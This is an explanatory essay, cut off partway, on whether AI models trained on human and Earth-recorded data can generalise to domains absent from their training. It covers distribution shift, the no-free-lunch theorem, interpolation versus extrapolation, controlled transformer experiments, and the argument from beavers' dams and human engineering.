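# Can AI trained on data from Earth generalise to domains it never saw? The evidence and the argument from beavers' dams

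## The question and what counts as a domain a model never saw

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers on inputs or tasks that were absent or very rare in its training data. A forecast that fits one set of conditions often fails under another, and statisticians have long warned against trusting a curve outside the range of the data it was fitted to. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made this problem much broader. They learned from text, images and other records that people made on or near the Earth, and some people now expect them to do useful work in places and sciences that nobody has recorded yet.

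Others think that expectation is a mistake. Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, summed up the doubt in 2024 as "distribution in, distribution out". He thinks a model can become very good at reproducing the patterns in its data, but that for anything new people will have to do the work themselves or invent a different kind of machine. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, an episode of his podcast Doom Debates, Shapira replayed the interview and objected that models already take reasoning steps that the slogan leaves out. Another reply, from biology, is that natural selection gave beavers genes that lead them to build dams and gave humans no such genes, yet humans build far larger dams and have walked on the Moon. A learner can therefore succeed at things outside the conditions that formed it, and an AI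 model might do the same. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a version of this argument, pointing out that a bee cannot build a dam and a beaver cannot learn to build a hive, while a human who watches can learn both.

Much of this dispute is hard to judge until "training data", "new" and "go beyond" have clear definitions, which depend on how engineers build a model.

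### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine what it computes. They start out essentially random, so the probabilities are useless at first.

Pre-training is the stage that makes them useful. A computer takes a passage from the training text, say "Beavers build dams out of sticks and mud", feeds in the part up to "of", and compares the model's probabilities with the token that really follows. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If "sticks" got a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it got 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The computer then calculates, for each weight w, how the loss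 L would change if w rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. This procedure is gradient descent, and developers repeat it over trillions of tokens. Nobody types in facts or rules of grammar. Any regularity that lowers the loss, from spelling to the usual order of a proof, can end up in the weights. Shapira regards this as building high-level concepts from low-level material. Casado answers that people had already done the hard part by looking at the world, dividing it into concepts and writing the result down.

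After pre-training, developers refine the model. Improvements increasingly come from this later stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific report. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of software. A checking program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The training data therefore includes the model's own attempts, some of which may be things no human ever wrote. These attempts all belong to the training distribution (the range of examples the model learned from, and their frequencies) as much as any web page does.

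A finished model's weights normally stay fixed during use, but it can still pick up a task from the prompt. If a user explains a made-up code, gives three coded sentences with their solutions and asks for a fourth, a capable model can often solve it. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves no trace of the code in the weights. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers on computer processing of language, treat it as a form of generalisation across tasks. They also complain that few studies had examined how the test tasks relate to the pre-training data.

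### What it means to generalise

Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. Let P be the training distribution, which fixes both how often each input occurs and which answers go with it, and let Q be the distribution of cases on which someone tests the model. If h(x) is the model's output and ℓ(y, h(x)) is the penalty for giving that output when the right answer is y, the model's error on the test cases is the average penalty

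ε_Q(h) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Q [ ℓ(y, h(x)) ].

A model h generalises from domain P to domain Q if its error on Q, ε_Q(h), is low after training only on examples from P. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses this setup, with P called the "source" and Q the "target".

The easy case is Q = P, where the test examples are new but come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain that training usually works here because the average loss on the training sample approaches the true average loss as the number of examples grows. A model that does well on the training sample should therefore also do well on new examples. Even this takes more than repetition, since a model that could only recite its training examples would fail on new ones.

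That guarantee no longer holds once Q differs from P. Tamang and colleagues count any difference between the two as out-of-distribution, even one as small as a chatbot's users asking about cooking slightly more often than the topic came up in its training text. The dispute over AI is about a stronger kind of difference, where inputs or tasks are absent from P or extremely rare in it.

Data from P cannot by themselves determine what happens for inputs that P does not contain. Suppose someone hangs weights of up to one kilogram on a spring and finds that the stretch is always proportional to the load. Two rules fit these records equally well. The stretch may be proportional for any load, or it may be proportional only up to one kilogram, after which the metal gives way. More measurements below one kilogram cannot show which rule is right. Chen and Xia prove the general result that where Q puts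 probability on inputs outside the support of P (roughly, the region where P has any probability), the relation between x and y under P is arbitrary, and so is any average over that region.

Something other than the data must therefore determine which rule the model learns. Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same data equally well, such as a preference for smooth or simple rules. Chen and Xia recover a usable guarantee by assuming that the model's outputs and the penalty do not change abruptly. They match each new input with inputs near it in the training data, and their upper limit on the error grows with the distance between the matched inputs and the difference between the correct answers at those points. A model whose inductive bias happens to suit the world can have an error far below this limit,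 but the proof that the data leave the rule open gives no reason to expect that a model's bias will suit the world or that it won't.

### Four kinds of novelty

How bad this is in practice depends on what has changed. The mildest case is covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule linking them to answers does not, so P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Tamang and colleagues use a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for a model trained on pictures of dogs on grass. The picture is unusual, but the correct label is still "dog". Models can still fail in such cases, often because they learned to rely on the grass.

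New combinations of known parts are a different case. Hupkes and colleagues define compositional generalisation as systematically recombining known elements to handle inputs built from them. For example, 1,000 adjectives and 10,000 nouns make ten million pairs, and any body of text will lack many of the sensible ones. A reader who knows both words still understands a pair they haven't seen before.

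A domain can also be new because its examples are larger or longer than those in the training data. Researchers can test for this by training only on examples below some threshold of a measurable property, such as the number of words in a sentence. Hupkes and colleagues cite an experiment that split ordinary translation data by length and put the longer sentences in the test set.

Formally, new combinations and greater length are both covariate shift, since the rule has not changed. They deserve separate treatment because resemblance to old examples helps much less than in other cases of covariate shift. A picture of a dog at dusk looks rather like one taken at noon, but no shorter sum is close enough to a sum of two 25-digit numbers to give the answer, so the learner needs the procedure for addition.

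The hardest kind is a changed or unknown rule, where P(y|x) itself differs. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. A classifier given only those three words can't be right about both. Tamang and colleagues describe a fox shown to a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog", so it can't output the right answer. In some cases, adding information to the input solves the problem. If the input also names the product under review, a single wider rule covers both reviews, and only the input is new. Prompts do the same for language models, because an instruction such as "classify this by tone" specifies which rule applies, but whoever writes the prompt has to know the rule.

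(The names for these shifts are a mess. Hupkes and colleagues call a change in P(y|x) "label shift", Tamang and colleagues call it "semantic shift", and the paper on autonomous systems reserves "label shift" for a change in how common each label is.)

The kind of novelty depends on the question as well as on the object. If a model is asked whether a photograph taken on Mars shows a rock, the light and colours may be unfamiliar, but the rule for recognising a rock is the same as on Earth, so only the input is new. If the model is asked how the rock formed, and Mars had some process with no counterpart on Earth, then the link between appearance and origin has changed, and a confident answer based on Earth's geology could be wrong.

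Adding numbers with more digits than any training example had is a clear case of greater length. The rule is always to add column by column and carry. Memorising sums can't replace the rule even at familiar lengths, since there are about 10²⁰ ordered pairs of numbers with ten digits or fewer, far more than any training set could list.

Nobody, human or machine, can translate a sentence of a language invented yesterday without some clue to its meaning, because its rules are unknown. If the prompt includes a grammar and a word list, the task becomes mostly one of combining familiar kinds of parts according to stated instructions, since inventors of languages generally rely on nouns, verbs, tenses and so on. A game whose rules the player must discover also starts with unknown rules, and anyone's first few moves are guesses, but the player can produce the missing evidence by acting and watching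 what happens.

Physics at energies that no experiment has reached is hard to classify. If present theory holds there, the case is one of greater size, with the same equations and larger numbers. If unknown particles appear, the rule is different. Physicists can't tell which until they measure, and the spring has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A model could extend the known equations correctly, which is all the data allow, and still be wrong.

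### What "Earth-bound" means

Distance from the Earth is a poor measure of how new a domain is to a model, because a model can be trained on a great deal of data about places where no human has ever been. People recorded nearly all training data on or near the Earth, but it includes astronomers' observations of stars that no one will visit, photographs that rovers sent back from Mars, and textbook theories that physicists intend to hold everywhere.

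A pendulum takes roughly 2π√(L/g) to swing back and forth, where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. A one-metre pendulum takes about 2.0 seconds on the Earth and would take about 4.9 seconds on the Moon. Suppose one model learns only from recordings of pendulums in laboratories on the Earth. Gravity hardly varies in those recordings, so they contain almost no information about its effect, and the Moon is fully outside that model's training distribution. Another model learns from physics books, which contain the formula and the Moon's gravity. For that model, the lunar pendulum is a familiar kind of problem with new numbers, even though neither model was trained on a recording of a pendulum on the Moon.

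A familiar place can also become a new domain. In *Earth Is the Training Distribution*, Pharand-Deschênes observes that human institutions took shape during some 11,700 years of unusually stable climate, and that AI models trained on records from that period now face weather extremes outside the range of their data. He is arguing for limits on computing, but this observation does not depend on that argument. Even in a city with a century of measurements, a record-breaking heatwave can be further from a weather model's training data than a well-photographed crater is from an image model's.

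The useful test is to ask which conditions differ in the new setting, and whether the training data either varied those conditions or contained a rule that covers them. These conditions could include gravity, temperature, scale and chemistry, but not location by itself. The word "domain" is too loose to settle the question. Hupkes and colleagues use it for collections of text that differ in topic or style, and concede that it has no precise definition. Anyone who draws the boundaries finely enough can make almost any task fall outside the domains in the training data.

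It is also hard to verify that a domain was missing from the training data, because the makers of most leading models do not publish theirs. Hupkes and colleagues have a separate category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume a gap between training and test data without checking it. Claims that a model succeeded on something "it never saw" often belong in that category, as do claims that it failed because the thing was new.

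### Can it work at once, can it learn, can it surpass its teachers?

Even when everyone agrees that a domain is new, people ask different questions about it. One is whether a model can work there at once, with fixed weights and no evidence about the domain beyond the input itself. Machine-learning researchers call this domain generalisation. They use the term domain adaptation when the learner gets data from the new domain, which is the distinction Chen and Xia draw. Tamang and colleagues subdivide domain adaptation by whether those data come with correct answers.

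Whether a model can learn the new domain after contact with it is therefore a separate question. A model can sometimes learn a domain where immediate success is impossible, as with the undiscovered game. Contact may mean worked examples in a prompt, further training, or experiments whose results the model receives. A system that needs ten examples and one that needs ten million can both learn a domain, but only the first is much use where data are scarce or each trial uses up a spacecraft.

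*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises readers to judge general intelligence by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. It compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth takes longer to study a map but can then drive to places she has never been. The page also notes that humans have flown faster than a peregrine falcon and dived deeper than a sperm whale in machines they designed, and that people had to learn to build skyscrapers and moon rockets because the skill is not in anyone's genes. Rocket engineers had Newton's mechanics, wind tunnels and many failed test flights to learn from. The Moon landing is therefore evidence about learning a domain after encountering it, but rather weak evidence about getting a new domain right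 at the first attempt.

Whether a model can surpass the people who produced its data is a separate question, because doing so need not involve a new domain. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at a game with fixed and public rules. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that its programmers could not have listed the winning moves for it, since they were weaker players than the machine had to be. Instead, they gave it a way to search through possible continuations. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, applies the point to language models, which might learn general reasoning skills from people and then use them faster and with fewer mistakes. Conversely, a model could work out how to play a wholly unfamiliar game and still play it worse than a child.

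Casado and Shapira mix these matters in the 2024 exchange. Casado says that a model does what the average person of the last 3,000 years would have done, which is a claim about surpassing people. He also says, almost at the same moment, that much of what people do tomorrow will be new, which is a claim about unfamiliar domains. Shapira replies that most jobs don't require new concepts, and gives his own day at home with his children and his computer as an example. He adds that anyone who doubts a fixed model can form new concepts should imagine one that does another training run while in use. Both replies may be right, but neither addresses the claim that a model with fixed weights and no fresh evidence will fail in a domain its data left out. Someone could accept that claim and still expect the same model to do new science if it had a laboratory and time to learn from it.

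## The argument that models cannot go beyond their training data

The claim that models cannot go beyond their training data has at least three versions, and evidence against one often doesn't refute the others. The strictest, the nothing-new claim, is that a model can only reproduce what its data contain. The recombination claim is that a model can put known pieces together in new ways but cannot come up with a new kind of piece. The distance claim is that a model does worse as cases become less like the ones it trained on, which doesn't rule out success on any of them.

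### Who holds which version

Hardly anyone, when asked directly, defends the claim that models can produce nothing new. The AI researcher Yann LeCun came close in a clip that Shapira replays. He argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn it, even a future "GPT-5000". Shapira typed the question into GPT-3.5 and got the right answer. Perhaps some text did contain the fact, or the model pieced it together from related facts. Only the second would refute the claim that models can produce nothing new, but LeCun's forecast was wrong either way. Nobody can read a whole training set to check, and it is easy to underestimate what is in one.

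The claim that models can produce nothing new is false if it is only about output. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it can produce any text, including text nobody has ever written. The important question is whether it produces correct new answers more often than chance would explain.

Casado rejects the claim that models produce nothing new. In the full 2024 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, he remarks that "nobody says that you're not gonna see new stuff", because averaging known cases produces cases that were not in the data. His own position combines the other two versions of the argument. He holds that new output has to be "linearly interpolatable", meaning roughly that it lies on a straight line between known cases, and that errors grow where data are rare. He makes a large exception for systems simple enough to extrapolate from,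 where he expects great results even out of distribution.

Casado worries about rare cases because he thinks most kinds of task are rare, even though most individual tasks are of common kinds. His example is a helpdesk chatbot that answers 90% of tickets, when 85% of the tickets are password resets and people still have to deal with half of the distinct problems. A model could therefore do very well on a typical day's work but still handle most of what makes the work hard badly.

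Vishal Misra, a Columbia University professor whose research Casado cites, makes the recombination claim in its strongest form. In *Language models*, Misra (2025) imagines a model trained on physics from before 1915 and given unlimited computing power. He thinks it could refine Newtonian calculations and connect existing results creatively, but would never arrive at Einstein's relativity, because that would require giving up absolute time and proposing spacetime, which he describes as "creating a new conceptual structure, not navigating within an existing one".

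The dates in Misra's example are a problem. Einstein gave up absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski proposed spacetime in 1908, so the model's training data would have included both ideas. It would have lacked the finished general theory, in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime. An earlier cutoff would fix this, but Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905, and it isn't clear whether Einstein created a new structure or rearranged existing ideas. The recombination claim needs a way to distinguish the two, and Misra's thought experiment doesn't provide one.

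Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student working on AI alignment, defended a strong form of the distance claim in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, a 2023 debate with Shapira. He said that the capabilities of learning systems "very closely hew to the structure and the geometry of the data". In his view, a model that writes moving poetry must have had data that distinguish moving poems from dull ones, such as human ratings or the results of an experiment in which the model tries out poems and records which ones make people cry. When Shapira asked whether an AI of 2028 could copy a strawberry cell by cell, Pope thought it probably couldn't, because there is little relevant data or theory for anyone to use.

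Pope still expected systems that deserve the name "superintelligence" fairly soon, by which he meant systems that know a great many useful things and can combine them. Existing data cover so much that even someone who ties capability closely to data can expect very powerful machines. His version of the argument also allows a model to enter a new domain by collecting data there.

In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a 2023 essay in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of her field after reading 20 textbooks. Reading 180 more would not give her a superhuman grasp of physics, because they mostly repeat what she knows. Lee suspected that AI would be limited by existing knowledge in the same way, and that its performance on many tasks would level off near the human level. In his view, progress beyond the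 frontier takes trial and error in the world, as when Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials in search of a light bulb filament.

Lee is persuasive about the filament, where only tests could supply the missing facts, but less so about the student. A mathematician who has read every textbook can still prove a theorem that none of them contains, without making any new observations, by working out the consequences of what they already know. Lee accepts that his limit applies to humans as much as to machines. He doesn't think people have any "special sauce" and allows that AI may eventually surpass them at almost all cognitive tasks.

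### From fitting to failure

Behind the recombination and distance claims there is usually an argument of this sort:

1. Training fits a model to examples.
2. A fitted model can only interpolate, that is, predict between known cases.
3. A new domain requires extrapolation, or prediction beyond the range of known cases.
4. Therefore the model fails in a new domain.

The first premise is true, provided that "examples" includes the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The second depends on what is being fitted. Take the spring from the previous section, and suppose that it stretches 10 centimetres per kilogram and that the records stop at one kilogram. One way to predict the stretch under a two-kilogram load is kernel smoothing, which takes an average of the recorded stretches and gives more weight to those with similar loads:

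ŷ(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the recorded loads, the yᵢ are the stretches, and K is a positive number that is larger when two loads are closer. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so this method will never predict more than 10 centimetres, however heavy the load. A straight line fitted to the same records predicts 20 centimetres. That prediction is right if the stretch stays proportional to the load, because a line is then the right kind of rule to fit.

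In the interview with Cognitive Revolution, Casado describes the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as basically kernel smoothing. This is partly right. Attention, a central operation in a transformer, computes positive weights that add up to one and uses them to take an average, much as in the formula above. But it averages lists of numbers that the model has computed from the tokens in the prompt, not answers stored from the training data. The model then puts the result through other, nonlinear operations and repeats the whole process over many layers. The upper limit on the smoother's predictions therefore does not apply to transformers. Shapira objects to Casado's description on similar grounds, and Casado concedes in passing that the real mechanism is more complex.

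This removes one reason for thinking that a transformer can't extrapolate, but gives no reason to think it will extrapolate correctly, since a flexible machine can also continue a pattern in absurd ways.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s, provides a more general argument for the limit. Suppose there are three switches, each on or off, and an unknown rule determines whether a lamp lights for each of the eight settings. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees what happens for six of the settings and has to predict the other two. Four rules still fit, and in these the lamp is on for both remaining settings, on for only the first, on for only the second, or off for both. Whatever method the learner uses, it will get an average of one of the two settings right across those four rules, which is no better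 than tossing a coin.

The same calculation works for any number of inputs. If all possible rules are weighted equally, every learning method has the same average accuracy on inputs it hasn't seen. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias to beat chance.

That limit is real, but it doesn't support the argument above. The theorem applies equally to new cases that lie between old ones and to those that lie beyond them. If it showed that models can't extrapolate, it would also show that they can't interpolate, and that people can't do either.

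The result also depends on giving every possible rule equal weight. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings and therefore 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them can be written as a computer program shorter than 1,000 bits. Nearly all the rules in the average are patternless tables, which can be learned only by looking up every entry. If the real world mostly follows short rules, a learner that prefers short rules will do far better than chance, and this preference will make its predictions worse only in chaotic worlds that don't exist.

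Shapira relies on a similar idea when he answers Casado. He argues that the universe has low entropy, meaning that it divides into recognisable objects and obeys fairly simple laws, so a system that learns this structure can apply it far from its training data. He may be right about the universe, but only an experiment can show whether a given model has learned that structure or a shortcut.

### Why "interpolation" is a poor description

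The third premise, that new domains require extrapolation, assumes a clear boundary between interpolation and extrapolation. With one variable, the boundary is clear, because a load of 0.7 kilograms lies between the recorded loads and a load of two kilograms does not. For more variables, researchers often use the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. With two variables, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Predictions inside the hull count as interpolation, and all others count as extrapolation.

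Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that the convex hull of the training examples is of little use as a boundary for the data that modern systems handle. They conclude that in a dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the hull. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in it.

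A simplified calculation shows why. Let there be n training points with d independent coordinates, and draw one more point from the same source. On any one coordinate, the chance that the new point sets neither a record high nor a record low is (n − 1)/(n + 1). The chance that it stays within the old range on every coordinate is

((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ

With 1,000 training points and independent coordinates, the chance that a new point from the same distribution falls within the training range on every coordinate is about 98% for 10 coordinates, 14% for 1,000 and 0.25% for 3,000. A point outside the range on even one coordinate is outside the convex hull of the training data. These figures overstate the chance of being inside the hull, because the hull fills only part of the box defined by the ranges. The pixels of a real image are not independent, so the numbers don't apply directly to photographs,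 but the chance still falls as the number of coordinates grows.

New points fall outside the hull for an even simpler reason when the dimensions outnumber the examples. Two points on a sheet of paper have a line segment as their hull, and a third point chosen at random will practically never land on it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) generalises this, describing a hull so flat that checking whether new points lie inside it is useless. Reducing the number of dimensions doesn't necessarily help. According to *Over-parameterization* (2022), all the test images in image classification fall outside the hull of the training images, and classifying them takes significant extrapolation even with only 64 features per image.

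Image classifiers often correctly classify test images that lie outside the convex hull of their training data. If "interpolation" means staying inside that hull, then the premise that fitted models can only interpolate is false, because they often extrapolate. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) implies that they do so even on test examples from the same source as the training data.

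None of this shows that models generalise to new domains. An ordinary photograph of a cat is outside the hull, and so is a microscope image unlike any in the training data. A classifier might label the cat correctly and the microscope image at random, even though both count as extrapolation under the usual definition. Balestriero and colleagues sensibly conclude that this definition is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise.

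Anyone who still says that models only interpolate must therefore mean something else, probably that models succeed only on cases similar to the training data. Shapira presses Casado on how to measure that similarity. Almost every long prompt is a new string of tokens, so exact repetition can't be the measure. If people decide that a task was similar only after they have seen a model do it, the claim can't be proved wrong and predicts nothing. Casado complains that the other side keeps producing surprising anecdotes but never a theory of how a model would get outside its distribution. Both complaints are fair. To make progress, researchers need to settle the training data and the measure of novelty before they test the model.

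### Experiments with fully known training data

The makers of large models rarely allow this, so researchers train small ones from scratch on data they generate themselves. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) is an early example. Its transformer had 9.5 million weights, and its training data contained no language. Each training sequence consisted of numbers x and the matching values f(x) for some function f, and the model had to predict the next value. Every sequence used a new function, about a billion in all, so the model had to infer the function from the prompt, which is a very clean form of in-context learning.

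One model learned from an equal mixture of straight lines and cosine waves. Given points from a new line or a new wave, it continued the pattern. The next test used points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, which makes a wave that climbs. The model's predictions were reasonable when either part dominated, but when both contributed substantially, they were erratic and did not follow the points in the prompt.

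Another experiment tested waves that were rare in training. The average frequency was 1, and frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 were so unlikely that the model would have seen about 100 in a billion sequences. The model handled moderately rare frequencies but failed at the extremes. This supports the distance claim, though performance held up well over some distance before it dropped sharply.

The failure on sums looks like evidence against even the recombination claim, since the model had both parts and could not put them together. But every function in its training was either a line or a wave, and none was ever a sum. Misra describes in-context learning as approximately Bayesian, and his group has measured a close match in controlled settings. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h and updates it in the light of data D:

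P(h | D) = P(D | h) · P(h) / P(D)

If a hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h) of zero, no data can raise it. A perfect Bayesian that took its priors from this training set would give sums of functions zero probability, so it would also get them wrong. The model's failure may therefore come from learning its training distribution too well. Ordinary text rules out much less. It contains algebra lessons in which people add functions, and records such as sea levels that go up and down with the tide while rising slowly over the years.

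*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a setting closer to language. It tested whether the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, follow general rules or imitate the training data. The puzzles used strings of letters and two kinds of operation. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. A typical puzzle names two operations, and the model has to write the string after each.

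A model got 100% of its full solutions exactly right on pairs of operations it had trained on, 0.01% on new pairings of familiar operations, and 0% when the test included an operation absent from the training data. A more lenient score, which measures overlap with the correct text from 0 to 1, fell more gradually, from 1 on the trained pairs to 0.69 on new pairings, 0.45 when one operation was unfamiliar and 0.29 when all of them were.

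The zeros for absent operations are less damning than they look, because the name of an unseen operation is like a word from an invented language that comes without a dictionary. The new pairings are a fairer test, because the model had all the information it needed. Here is how Zhao and colleagues break down the results:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
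|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the model shifts correctly and then goes wrong. The training pairs suggest why. In them, only a rotation ever follows a shift, so "after a shift, rotate" fits the data as well as "do what the second word says". The model seems to have learned something like the first rule. In the second row the roles are reversed, and only a shift ever follows a rotation. The paper's explanation is that the model falls back on the most similar pair it has seen, which amounts to much the same thing. As in the problem of the spring, two rules fit the data, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

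In the last two rows, rotating and then shifting gives the same final string as shifting and then rotating (CCYRN for APPLE), so a model that applies the operations in the familiar order gets every answer right but writes down the wrong intermediate step. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of pattern-matching, and it does show that the steps a model writes down can be a bad guide to whether it followed the instructions.

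Models also failed on lengths they had not seen in training. Those trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, and tended to add or drop letters until the result had four. Those trained on puzzles with one number of steps failed on puzzles with other numbers of steps. But a model quickly learned to handle the missing kind of example when it was trained further on a set in which about 0.015% of the examples were of that kind. In a set the size of all possible four-letter strings, that would be about 70 examples. These results suggest that a model would struggle if it had to work in a new domain at once, but could do well if it were able to learn there.

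The authors conclude that the mismatch between training and test data governs success, rather than the model's architecture or size. They back this up with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where R_test is the average penalty on test cases, R̂_train is the average on the n training examples, B is the largest possible penalty, and Δ measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). But this is only an upper limit and, as with Chen and Xia's, the true error can be far below it. Once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals B, and the formula permits anything from perfection to total failure. (The last term is also correct only for a model chosen before anyone drew the sample. A model fitted to the sample needs a further allowance, because it may have memorised it.)

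Their claim about architecture is hard to reconcile with some of the research they cite. Cho and colleagues (2024) got strong generalisation in arithmetic by changing a transformer's inductive bias, building the structure of the task into the way it represents the positions of digits. If this change helps a model solve problems longer than those in its training data, then the distance between training and test data can't be the only thing that matters.

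### From small models to large ones

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern of failure across models of very different sizes, which they trained with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. The trends were also similar when they fine-tuned two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with 8 and 14 billion weights, which had given random answers to these puzzles beforehand. In the experiments by Yadlowsky and colleagues, larger models were generally better at recognising which family of functions a prompt came from, though not in every comparison, but this skill applies within the training distribution.

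These experiments increased the size of the model but not the variety of its training data. Training on only two operations on letters favours the general rule no more in a model with 3 billion weights than in one with 62,000. Large language models train on an enormous range of tasks, many of which share rules, and a shortcut that works for one task will often fail on another. That should favour general rules over shortcuts, though the letter puzzles can't show by how much. The fine-tuned models had already had this broad training, which makes their failures more telling, but further training on a narrow set of puzzles also rewards narrow rules. In normal use, someone would explain the operation in the prompt, and the model would then be following instructions.

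Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their experiment with a model that handles tokens, as language models do, but couldn't get it to learn the task properly. They left open how their results carry over to language, where it is unclear what would count as a family of tasks or a sum of two tasks. Zhao and colleagues admit that strings of letters may not capture the richness of natural language, and that they can't measure how much a test differs from a commercial model's training data.

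The small-model results are therefore best read as proof that a transformer can fit its training data perfectly and still miss a rule that a person would consider obvious. They are a strong reason not to infer from good performance on familiar cases that a model has learned the general rule, but they don't establish that a model trained on broader data must fail in the same way. For the largest models, the claim about distance from the training data is plausible but hard to test, because only their developers can measure that distance.

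## The argument from beavers' dams and human engineering

The dam argument avoids the problem of unpublished training data because it concerns a different learner, the human brain. We know without searching any records that our distant ancestors were never selected for their ability to pour concrete or launch rockets.

### From a honeycomb dam to the Moon

The example of the bee and the beaver predates Bostrom and Yudkowsky's 2014 handbook chapter. Keenan (2008) used it in a blog post about how hard it is to build AI. In that version, a human watches both animals, thinks "Oh, I see how to do it" and builds a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Keenan uses the story to explain a definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The story almost certainly comes from an essay of that title, which Yudkowsky had published a few weeks earlier, on 28 October 2008.

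A later discussion page, *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, summarises the essay's proposal. Yudkowsky starts from a system's optimisation power, which is roughly how unlikely an outcome it can bring about on purpose. He then divides by what the system cost:

intelligence ≈ optimisation power / (resources used, or earlier optimisation of the system)

By this measure, a beaver scores badly even if its dam is excellent, because that one skill took a very long period of natural selection to develop. A person who builds an equally good dam after watching for an afternoon scores much higher.

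Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the animals to show what AI lacked. Deep Blue had mastered chess but couldn't even play checkers, so in their view its competence was narrow, like that of every living thing except *Homo sapiens*. They used the Moon landing to warn engineers that the designer of a general AI can't list the situations it will meet, as the designer of a toaster can. Humans reached the Moon even though nothing in our ancestors' lives resembled a vacuum. The two assumed that a general AI would act in unfamiliar domains, and they worried about how to make it safe there. They didn't try to prove that any particular way of building AI would produce a general one.

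The honeycomb returns in LessWrong's *General intelligence*, a wiki entry last edited in 2025, where a human looks at the hive and the dam and imagines a gigantic dam with honeycomb reinforcement inside. This is a good picture of learning but a poor one of radical novelty, since the human has seen both parts and only has to combine them. Someone who thinks that models can recombine known pieces but can't invent new kinds of piece could accept the honeycomb dam quite happily. (Imagining a dam is also a good deal easier than building one that holds.)

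The online resources of If Anyone Builds It make the same argument with falcons and whales instead of beavers. People outdid both animals at flying and diving, although humans' ancient ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. But this version includes the concession that selection did somehow favour ancestors who were good at solving problems, "broadly construed", so humans are not an example of a learner that practised one narrow skill and turned out to have a completely different one.

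In his reply to Casado, Shapira argues from apes and doesn't mention beavers or dams. A relatively small genetic difference separates humans from other apes, but humans can think about new domains and went "to space within one or two generations". He infers that AI may need only a few more ideas, perhaps as important as the transformer, to become generally intelligent. He says this might take 50 years but doesn't expect it to take 500.

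This claim is stronger than the dam argument because it is about how near general intelligence is, as well as whether it is possible. It is also less secure. A few genetic changes may have had a large effect only because the ape brain was already nearly suitable, and nobody knows whether today's AI models are in a similar position. A small number of changes can also be hard to find, just as a six-digit code to a safe can be hard to guess.

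### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets the argument out formally. It can be put like this:
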